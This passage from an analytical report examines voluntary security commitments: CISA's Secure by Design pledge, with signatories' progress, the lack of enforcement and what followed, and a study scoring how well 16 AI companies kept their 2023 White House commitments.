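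Microsoft's changes have several possible causes. Its review covers 18 months of work, longer than the pledge had existed, and describes that work as part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme announced in November 2023. Microsoft had already begun adding CWE codes in January 2024. It expanded its logs after US officials' emails were stolen in 2023, completing a plan from October of that year. Computer Weekly reported that the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major incidents, prompted further changes to the programme. Microsoft assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme, and a voluntary pledge with no penalties is unlikely to explain an effort of that size.

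Snowflake credited the pledge for its login rule, but it would have been under pressure to require MFA even if CISA had not asked. In 2024 intruders used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers through accounts that had no MFA.

Disclosure policies were also spreading among companies outside the pledge. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, most of which do not sell software. Half of them gave outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities in 2023, and 37 did by January 2025. The number with a full disclosure programme rose from 19 to 29. New European rules on cybersecurity may have encouraged this. So a similar rise among the pledge's signatories would not show that the pledge caused it.

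The reports contain some signs that the pledge had an effect. Okta's security chief said that in making the commitment, the company had found exceptions to some of its secure settings and planned to close them. Fortinet wrote that it decided to measure patching because of a CISA video about how data on road deaths had led to safer cars. But *Fortinet's Secure-by-Design Commitments* does not date the software releases it compares, so it cannot show that the jump in upgrades came after Fortinet signed. Sophos wrote its promise on CVE records specifically for the pledge, and the change went against its short-term interest because it makes the company's mistakes public. In late June 2024, Microsoft started issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, which went beyond the pledge.

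Cable told The Record that the pledge was already having "significant impacts across the internet ecosystem" and had exceeded expectations. He also said it had let companies make gradual improvements faster than before, a narrower claim that the evidence supports better. The pledge seems to have led some companies to measure what they were doing, close gaps and publicly announce dates. There is little sign that it started any of the large engineering programmes that take up much of the reports. All of this evidence comes from companies that chose to report, which are probably the ones with the most progress to report.

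### Fortinet, a signatory that attackers kept targeting

Fortinet's record makes it hard to use the pledge as a guide to safe products. The company helped write the pledge, signed early and reported on all seven goals, but attackers kept breaking into its firewalls, which are valuable targets because they sit between a company's network and the internet.

In January 2026, Cal OES, California's emergency services agency, warned of a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on Fortinet products. Its *Fortinet Authentication Bypass Cyber Advisory* (2026) cited a security company that had seen intruders changing the settings of Fortinet firewalls, and a news report on whether they were getting into fully patched ones. For its work on vulnerability classes, Fortinet had chosen SQL injection and buffer overflows. A login bypass belongs to neither class, so eliminating both would not have prevented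 this flaw.

In June 2026, a large collection of login details for Fortinet devices, known as FortiBleed, came to light. McKerchar, who works for a competitor, described it as part of a wider campaign against devices at the edge of company networks, and said it led CISA to issue an alert. MFA is the standard defence against stolen passwords. Fortinet had reported 95% MFA adoption for customers' cloud accounts, but that figure did not cover logins to the firewalls themselves.

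The same campaign revealed a hidden defect in Sophos's MFA. Some accounts on customers' firewalls had never been used, so nobody had set up a second factor for them. An attacker who guessed the password of such an account could log in first and register their own phone as the second factor. Sophos found no sign of widespread compromise. It now emails the setup code to the account's owner and cancels it after 24 hours. MFA adoption figures would not have revealed the problem, because the attacker would have been counted as another customer using MFA.

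Fortinet has responded by reaffirming its long-term support for CISA's principles, according to *Fortinet Secure by Design* (2026), a September notice from Softprom, which distributes Fortinet's products. Windsor had earlier called removing vulnerability classes an ongoing process and pointed to Fortinet's "radical transparency" in publishing flaws.

This defence has some merit. Fortinet never promised that its products would have no flaws, attackers concentrate on widely used firewalls, and a company that publishes its flaws can look worse than one that hides them. But a customer choosing a firewall would still need to know how often attackers break into Fortinet's devices compared with similar ones from other makers, and whether that rate has fallen since 2024. Fortinet's reports on the pledge give neither figure.

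### What a fair comparison would need

No published study appears to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Such a study seems possible, because researchers have done comparable work on formal security certificates. *sec-certs* (2023) matched public vulnerability records to products certified under the Common Criteria, a scheme in which vendors pay for their own evaluations. It found 3,114 vulnerabilities in 362 products and tested whether products that had passed stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe ones.

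A study of the pledge could start in the same way, with public records that don't rely on companies' accounts of themselves. It could check what share of each company's CVE records include a CWE code, whether the company has a disclosure policy, and how often its products appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It would need several years of data from before May 2024, because a company that was already improving would probably have continued to improve anyway. It would also have to compare similar companies, such as two firewall makers, and account for how many customers each has.

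The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to sign. If careful companies were more likely to sign, signatories would look better even if the pledge had changed nothing. A researcher could partly address this by comparing the 68 companies that signed at the launch with the 180 that joined over the next six months, using the period before the later group signed, since both groups were willing to make the promise. Six months is a short time to detect a change in software, so this comparison would work better for disclosure policies and CVE records than for vulnerability classes.

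The number of CVEs would be a poor measure of success. When Sophos publishes the flaw that its AI search found, its count will go up, although its customers will be no less safe. Counting only exploited flaws avoids this problem but leaves out every defect that attackers have yet to find. Measuring those would require searching the products of signatories and non-signatories with the same tools and the same budget. AI has made such searches much cheaper than they were in 2024, but they work best with the source code, which companies that did not sign the pledge may not share.

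## The lack of enforcement and what became of the pledge

CISA openly says that it does not police the pledge. The text describes the pledge as "voluntary and not legally binding", and a disclaimer at the end adds that CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence" to it. The page of progress reports repeats the disclaimer and warns buyers that CISA does not vouch for the security of any listed company's products, and that a listing does not show that a company has met the minimum security standards in its federal contracts.

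CISA had no legal power to punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise, but it needed no special power to read what companies had published and say whether they had kept their promises. At the launch, its officials told CyberScoop that they were committed to measuring signatories' progress over the next year. Cable later told The Record that the agency would not judge the companies itself because it did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter". Companies would probably have spoken less freely at CISA's meetings if the agency had also been grading them.

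### What CISA planned in place of enforcement

In late 2024, Cable described an alternative that relied on publicity. CISA would keep companies on the list of signatories even if they did nothing, so that customers could see which had not acted on the pledge. It would publish its own reports, combining lessons from companies' posts with data it was collecting on CVE records and disclosure policies. A civil-society organisation would assess progress independently. For the second year, officials planned to require signatories to give up some of the "bad practices" listed in new government guidance.

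The web page of progress reports did appear, but it was so incomplete that readers could infer little from a signatory's absence. Being absent also brought little shame, because almost every other signatory was absent too.

CISA's data would have been more useful, because CVE records are public and a company cannot choose which of them outsiders count. The agency published an analysis of CVE records in August 2026, but it covered the whole industry. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), which describes the analysis, mentions no comparison between signatories and other companies.

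A month later CISA published a white paper on improving the quality of CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released its baseline metrics and partly because the paper did not deal with software identifiers. Both complaints are relevant to the pledge. Signatories had promised to identify the affected product in every record, and Cable had already admitted in 2024 that the standards for doing so could be improved. Without a published baseline, outsiders have to work out whether signatories' records got better.

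It is less clear what became of the civil-society review and the second-year goals. Cybersecurity Dive assessed the programme in April 2025 and mentioned neither. A version of CISA's pledge text recent enough to link to the progress reports still lists the original seven goals.

A second year of the pledge could have drawn on the guidance on bad practices. A January 2025 version, hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), advised software makers to publish a memory-safety roadmap for their existing products by the end of that year. The pledge had made such a roadmap optional. A goal based on the guidance would have specified the class of vulnerability and the deadline, and anyone could have checked whether the roadmap had been published.

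### Critics and defenders

One complaint was that companies got free publicity. Security Boulevard's *Pledge vs Reality* (2024) describes a company that announced repeatedly on LinkedIn that it was now "Secure by Design", as if signing had made it so. A company can advertise its signature on the first day, while any embarrassment over a missing report comes a year later, if at all. Because CISA does not remove anyone from the list of signatories, a company that does nothing can keep advertising.

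ISMS.online's *Why Vendors May Struggle to Maintain “Secure by Design” Momentum* quoted two security specialists who were worried about the lack of a penalty. Taimur Ijlal of the technology company Netify said that the pledge had no mechanism to make companies fully meet their commitments. Patrick Tiquet of Keeper Security, which makes a password manager, said that it gave companies no incentive beyond ethical responsibility. But he thought the pledge would become a basic expectation if customers insisted that their suppliers sign it and then checked that they followed through.

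Other critics found it hard to tell what would count as success. In *Secure by Design is important*, the author of the newsletter Boring AppSec did not object to CISA's ideas, but was unsure whether the initiative was a framework, a standard, a list or something else, and found the call to "take the pledge" odd. Loose drafting is part of the cause, but measuring secure design is also a hard research problem. *Security by Design in Perspective* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025) reviewed two years of work on secure software design and still listed the development of metrics among the main challenges. The difficulty is real, although Ghaffari-Tabrizi works for Google, which signed the pledge.

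Alrich, in *Secure by Design produced a great design, but not great security*, pointed out that after more than 250 companies had signed the pledge, attacks on insecure software were still doing great harm to the public and the government. He was right, but this harm is weak evidence about the pledge's effect, because most of the software in use at the time was older than the pledge.

Cable defended the pledge in the most detail. He valued the monthly meetings, each on a single goal, because engineers from different companies could speak candidly and learn from one another. He also told The Record that the pledge was speeding up small improvements and helping to create a new norm, with cloud companies starting to issue CVEs for flaws that customers did not need to patch themselves.

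The norm on cloud CVEs is the best of these arguments because outsiders can check it. Cable may have overstated it slightly when he said Microsoft had committed to filing CVEs for all vulnerabilities in its cloud products, since the policy Microsoft announced in June 2024 was for critical ones. The meetings may well have been useful, but this is hard to confirm from outside because the confidentiality that let engineers speak freely also kept customers from learning what they said.

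Timothy Chick of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made a psychological argument for the pledge. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that people and organisations are more likely to achieve a goal after committing to it publicly, and that others join when industry leaders do. Many companies did join. Snowflake fits his first point only in part, because it kept working on its promised login rule but missed the date it had set.

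Several signatories thought the pledge could work through buyers or the courts. Nelson (2024), in *Is CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge Toothless?*, interviewed three of them at the launch:

- Grant Geyer of Claroty, which protects industrial and medical equipment, thought companies would find it easier to adopt a standard that others had also accepted.
- Jonathan Trull of Qualys hoped that buyers would ask suppliers why they had not signed, and considered customers' money a stronger incentive than compliance rules.
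- Chris Henderson of Huntress said the pledge could change what people regard as "reasonable". He imagined a company that charges extra for MFA and has a customer who does not pay for it. If attackers then break into that customer's account, he asked, is the company negligent?

Henderson's idea is the most interesting of the three because it would give a voluntary promise some legal force without a new law. A court deciding what a reasonable software maker would have done could look at what hundreds of them had publicly agreed to. But he raised it as a question and did not cite a case. It would also work much better for visible practices, such as charging extra for MFA, than for hidden defects, because a customer would struggle to show that a reasonable company would have found a particular flaw in its code.

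Trull's hope has a different weakness, since careless companies could sign as easily as careful ones.

### The officials leave

Cable left CISA at the end of the Biden administration in January 2025. In April the programme's other two senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced that they were leaving too. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. The first 68 signatories' reports were due within weeks, and the three people who had done most to run the pledge had left or were about to leave.

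Neither Lord nor Zabierek gave a reason for resigning, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*. Lord said the effort was now bigger than CISA or the federal government and would endure. At the time, CISA faced accusations that its work on disinformation had targeted conservatives, and Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had promised to shrink the agency. Nextgov/FCW reported that the planned cuts seemed to go well beyond the disinformation work.

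A week before the resignations, a leaked memo from MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, indicated that CISA would stop supporting it. CISA reversed course within hours and extended the contract by about 11 months. Without the extension, signatories would have lost the system they needed to keep their promise to publish complete CVE records.

Industry was also pushing for less federal oversight. In March 2025 BSA, a large software trade group, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity". Its request did not mention Secure by Design, and BSA told Cybersecurity Dive that it looked forward to working with CISA as the agency "sharpens its focus". One person familiar with the project predicted that companies would "clap back" if CISA promoted the pledge again. The same person said the agency might renew the pledge but give it so few resources that it would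 effectively end.

This is decent evidence of general pressure on CISA, but weaker evidence of a campaign against the pledge. It suggests that CISA gained less goodwill than it had hoped by giving up its firmer draft.

CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency still urged companies to build security into their products, so that customers would not have to pay for bad design. She said its approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. She did not say who would take over the work or what would happen to the pledge.

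### The pledge in 2026

CISA kept using the Secure by Design name, and its bulletin on the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* described the initiative as current, alongside Secure by Demand, its advice for software buyers. Companies continued to sign the pledge into 2026.

The pledge therefore seems to be open to new signatories, but with little visible activity by CISA. The agency has had fewer people to spare. In October 2026, it published a strategy for the next four years that promised to deepen its partnerships. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency at the time as still recovering from major cuts to its workforce.

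CISA's most substantial recent work on the subject is its August 2026 review of vulnerabilities, which covers the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. According to Help Net Security, CISA found that opportunistic criminals committed most break-ins in that period by scanning the internet for known vulnerabilities in badly written software, without using advanced techniques or flaws unknown to the maker.

The same few kinds of mistake recurred, including injection flaws, memory errors and faulty access controls. MITRE calls a type of flaw a "stubborn weakness" if it has been on its list of the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. These weaknesses accounted for 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK said the catalogue had 1,484 entries and that additions in 2025 were about 20% above the trend of the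 previous two years.

CISA concluded that software makers should eliminate whole classes of vulnerability and publish roadmaps for the classes they cannot yet eliminate. This restates the pledge's goal on vulnerability classes in stronger terms. The agency said these flaws persist because of companies' culture and their failure to adopt Secure by Design.

The review shows that the problem was still large when the first year ended, but it does not test whether the pledge worked. It covers both signatories and companies that never signed, and much of the software that attackers exploited must have been written years earlier. The review period also began seven months before the pledge and ended less than five months after the first deadline, which is too soon for a large rewrite to show results.

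Help Net Security criticised the review for not addressing why years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered". It also said the review did not address companies' likely resistance to being asked by CISA to "own" their customers' security, which they may take to imply legal liability. CISA hopes that buyers will require security in their contracts and ask suppliers which classes of vulnerability they have eliminated. A supplier's answer would be more useful than its signature on the pledge, though most buyers could not check the answer.

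### The Software Safety Institute

Lord and Zabierek launched a non-profit called the Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presents it as a continuation of their work on the pledge. In their own announcement, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), Zabierek and Lord emphasize incentives more than promises. They argue that the industry rewards speed to market over customers' safety, so the burden falls on those least able to bear it. They plan to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise the public's expectations of software makers.

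Zabierek and Lord also think AI has made the problem more urgent. In their view, the defects AI is now finding have been in shipped software for years and belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago. Much of the advice in response is for customers to install updates faster. They doubt that customers can keep up, though they do not call the advice wrong.

One of the institute's first pieces of work concerns the quality of vulnerability records. The US standards agency, NIST, had asked for ideas on modernising its National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE records. Zabierek and Lord replied with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They argued that the main problem is that nobody is accountable for a record's quality when it is created, rather than how many records NIST can process. They recommended four structural changes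 that would make software makers responsible. The pledge had asked its signatories to take on the same responsibility voluntarily.

The institute could become something like the independent judge that Cable had wanted. It is outside government, so it can criticise companies without putting a partnership at risk, and its founders know the pledge's weak points. But they have not announced any plan to grade signatories, and because both helped design the pledge, they would not be entirely neutral about whether it worked. The institute launched with an appeal for donations and is looking for partners among organisations that build, buy or study software. If software makers paid for much of its work, it would face the same conflict of interest as a laboratory that evaluates its own clients.

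### Whether later promises learned from the pledge

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations released an open letter on cyber defence (Welch, 2026, *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*). They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*). Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatories.

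Many of the companies that signed OpenAI's letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, had made promises about security before. The letter's early list of signatories includes all eight of the larger companies that reported on the pledge in detail. It also includes Oracle, SAP and Adobe, which were missing from an earlier list of the pledge's signatories. The threat from AI may have led them to sign, but the letter was also easier to sign than the pledge.

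Rob Smith gives the closest reading of the Collective Cyber Defense letter's terms in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026). He agreed with the letter's warning but found no deadlines, sums of money, measurable targets or expiry date, and therefore no way to tell if the initiative had failed. The letter is weaker than the Secure by Design pledge on most points.

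| Question | Secure by Design pledge, 2024 | Open letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Seven goals for a company's own products | Three principles, with requests to four different audiences |
| What is the measure? | Each company chooses | Three measures, for cybersecurity companies only |
| What is the deadline? | One year from signing | None |
| Who reports? | Each company | Some companies have chosen to post their plans |
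| Who checks? | Not CISA | Buyers, if they ask |
| What happens on failure? | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | Bad publicity or a lost contract, if buyers act |

The letter does improve on the pledge in one respect. It calls on cybersecurity companies to judge their progress by how many organizations they protect, how fast they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These are results, whereas CISA would accept a blog post about a company's activities. Smith suggested that buyers ask about these results when they renew a contract. They could ask a supplier for its typical and slowest times to contain an attack, this year and last, and for the share of its fixes that failed their first test. He thought almost nobody reported that share.

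The three measures describe how well a company responds to attacks, not how many flaws its products contain, so a company could do well on all three while shipping as many hidden defects as before. The letter urges every organisation to raise its security standards for what it buys, builds and deploys, including code written by AI, but sets no measure for that.

Smith also noted that several signatories sell AI-based defences, so they were warning customers of a danger and selling them the remedy. He did not think they had written in bad faith, and he saw some value in a public position that others could hold them to eighteen months later. Chick made the same argument for the pledge, but the pledge, unlike the signatories' position, set a date when critics could ask for results.

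The British government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in July 2026, is somewhat more concrete. *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (SC Media, 2026) reported 60 signatories, including Microsoft. They agree to make security a board responsibility, encourage their suppliers to get a basic security certificate, and use a warning service run by the government's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre can presumably see which signatories use its service, so this promise is easier to check than most of CISA's goals. But the scheme mainly concerns how companies protect themselves, not the flaws in what they sell, and it too has no means of enforcement. In October, after years of relying on voluntary codes, the same government said it would consult on who should be liable for breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable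 for cyber breaches*).

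## The 2023 White House AI commitments and how companies scored

The White House appointed nobody to check whether AI companies kept the commitments they made to it in 2023. Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford later looked for published evidence that 16 companies had kept their commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies scored about 52% on average.

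### What the companies promised

The original White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The last column of this table gives the average score for each, from the preprint by Wang and colleagues, which has the fullest breakdown.

| Commitment | What each company promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have its own staff and outside experts test major new models for dangerous abilities and other risks | 35% |
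| Information sharing | Join a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 50% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from its own staff | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise audio and images made by its AI | 92% |
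| Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI | 35% |

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The companies promised to give significant attention to whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, or break into computers. They also promised to check whether the model could copy itself, what it could do when connected to other tools, and whether it was biased.

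The commitments on red-teaming and third-party reporting matter most for hidden defects, because both can reveal flaws that the developer does not know about. But the White House text sets no minimum amount of testing and specifies no test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back. A company could find a serious flaw, describe it in a report and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

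The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, a director at the think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

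### Which companies and which models

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

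The definition of a covered model changed between the first two groups of companies. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind GPT-4 could therefore have released a much better model than its last one without having to apply the promises on testing or reporting. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

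Neither version makes clear whether "current" means at the time of signing or at the time of each release. If the July standard rose as the industry advanced, it covered only models more powerful than every rival model. Both versions also exempt a smaller, cheaper variant of an existing model, even if far more people use it.

The September text also gave companies more room for judgement. They had to pay attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but it left each company to decide what was relevant. Companies could also limit their testing and information sharing to what their contracts allowed.

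### Turning vague promises into yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned 30 phrases from the White House text into yes-or-no indicators, with between two and seven for each commitment. They then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, safety policies and technical reports on models. They left out news stories, leaks and outside analysis. To catch documents they had missed, they ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the results by hand.

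Two of the paper's authors separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree on about half of yes-or-no questions. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Two people who had studied the text closely and had the same documents still disagreed on about one answer in four, so a company and the public could easily disagree too.

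The seventh commitment shows how much the researchers had to decide for themselves. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which are the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The White House did not explain what empowering them would involve. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if its documents did two things:

- They explicitly identified a trust and safety team.
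- They indicated that the team had adequate resources, or the authority to deal with risks.

Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their preparations for launching a model, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Wang and colleagues explain in the appendix to their preprint why others failed. Anthropic had described faster safety work as a company-wide goal, but the researchers found nothing about the powers of a particular team. Adobe had written about an AI ethics engineering team it set up four years earlier, but gave no clear evidence of the team's authority. Amazon's employee training on fairness and privacy did not count towards a pass.

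These scoring decisions are reasonable, but other graders could have decided differently. For example, Adobe might have passed if having a dedicated team had been enough. Inflection got a point here that OpenAI did not, although its overall score was less than half of OpenAI's. The difference on this point probably reflects what the two companies had written down more than how much power their safety staff had.

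Wang and colleagues were more lenient about protecting children, which is part of the same commitment. Meta received the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. They concluded that commitments this vague may not mean much.

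### How the companies scored

The highest scores went mostly to companies that signed in July 2023.

| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off date, whereas the others had at least 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign did better because the commitments fit their businesses more closely. Inflection, however, signed early and still scored poorly.

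The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI. Members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because companies earned points for sharing information by belonging to the forum. Amazon, for example, got two points that way, worth about 7 percentage points, or a fifth of the gap. The members are also mostly very large companies, with more staff to document their work.

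**Model-weight security** had the lowest average score, about 17%. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and no company met all three indicators. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Anthropic did not get the point for access controls because its policy covered them in general but did not specifically restrict access to the weights.

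On **third-party reporting**, the average score was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. Salesforce said its bug bounty programme met this commitment, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The low average surprised the researchers, since a company that rewards people for finding flaws has good reason to advertise the rewards. They linked it to earlier findings that fear of legal action deters outside researchers from testing AI systems. The White House text provides for rewards but, unlike CISA's pledge, not for protection from lawsuits.

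The 34.4% average probably understates how many companies kept this promise. Companies could either set up rewards for reporting weaknesses or add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so companies that chose only one, as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta did, scored 50%. Counting either option as enough would raise the average to 50%.

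All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing anything sensitive with the government, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models directly. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. Amazon described repeated testing for safety, security and fairness, but the researchers found no sign that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves.

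Every company published its models' capabilities, as Akerlof's account of markets would predict, because capabilities help to sell a product more than safety testing does. Amazon reported that it had used several kinds of red-teaming but did not report the results.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The conference version gives the mean score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%. The preprint's mean was 0.2 points lower, at 52.3%, because Salesforce scored 47% there rather than 50%. For weight security, the conference version gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. The 22.9% figure cannot be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored 66.7% or less, so the average could not exceed 20.8%. The preprint's text gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3%, but its chart shows 80% and 73%. The main findings do not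 depend on any of these figures.

### What a low score means

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did. A company could have excellent security for its model weights and still score zero because it kept the details private.

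Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Describing security measures in detail can help an attacker, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had published enough to meet each of the indicators on weight security. Their argument is persuasive for basic facts, since a company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how it works.

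Apple's 13% score depended partly on the details of what the indicators required. Apple had described manual and automated red-teaming of its models, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because its technical report did not specify which risks the tests covered. Its published safety evaluations did not count either, because the indicator required tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons. Apple may have done less than its rivals, but its score is not a good measure of how much less.

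High scores can also be misleading. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way, and would have scored 77% instead of 80% if watermarking were excluded. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. Apple was the outlier, scoring zero because it had announced plans to label AI-generated images but had shown no evidence of doing so.

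The researchers scored Palantir and Scale AI on software platforms instead of models. Both companies got 100% for watermarking but zero for protecting model weights, although the researchers accept that a commitment to protect weights makes little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

The overall score also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and third-party reporting has two, so a company gains more from thorough public reports than from paying outsiders to find flaws. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 48%, according to the preprint.

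The study is least informative about whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before July 2023. The automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so work that started before a company signed could earn points. As with CISA's pledge, some signatories may have promised what they were already doing.

Earlier reporting broadly supports these findings. For the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The article relied on what the companies told a journalist, so, like Wang and colleagues' study, it had no direct evidence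 of what happened inside them.

### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

1. Be precise. Each commitment should have a specific goal and make clear what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. Fit the commitment to the company. A developer of large models and a company that builds products on other people's models need different promises.
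3. Let the public check. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment, and whether they changed anything because of it.

The study found some good examples to copy. In 2024 the White House secured separate commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit the platforms they run. Anthropic had a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each. The page did not prove that Anthropic had kept its promises, but it let readers see what the company thought it was doing to keep them.

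The third recommendation, a reporting deadline, would probably not be enough by itself. CISA's pledge also asked for public reports, but companies published few that customers could compare. A deadline would work better combined with the first recommendation, so that every company had to answer the same questions. Getting companies to agree to that would be difficult, as CISA found.

### After the change of administration

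The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in 2025. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments, and it probably could not have, since they were the companies' own promises. But the White House showed little further interest in them. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The text of the commitments is now on the Biden White House archive site, which labels its pages as historical material.

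The next month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Wang and colleagues later praised the same page.

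In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic still describes red-teaming, bug bounties and public reports on its models, and labels each practice with the related promises. The labels include the Seoul commitments and the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, but not the 2023 White House commitments. So Anthropic has continued much of the work but made it harder for readers to connect it to the original promise.

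It is also unclear how long the promises last, because the text does not specify whose regulations would replace them or who decides. Anthropic already has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a California AI law. A company that wanted to drop the 2023 commitments could argue that laws like this one had replaced them, and a critic could reply that the White House meant federal rules.

By 2026 the Trump administration wanted something similar to the red-teaming commitment. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that called on AI companies to submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The request is more precise than the 2023 wording because it specifies how long testing should last,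 but it is still voluntary.

The government also applied pressure in other ways. Three days after the order, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Soon afterwards, OpenAI restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly because the government had asked it to. Chatham House describes these moves as a shift towards ad hoc government control.

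## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

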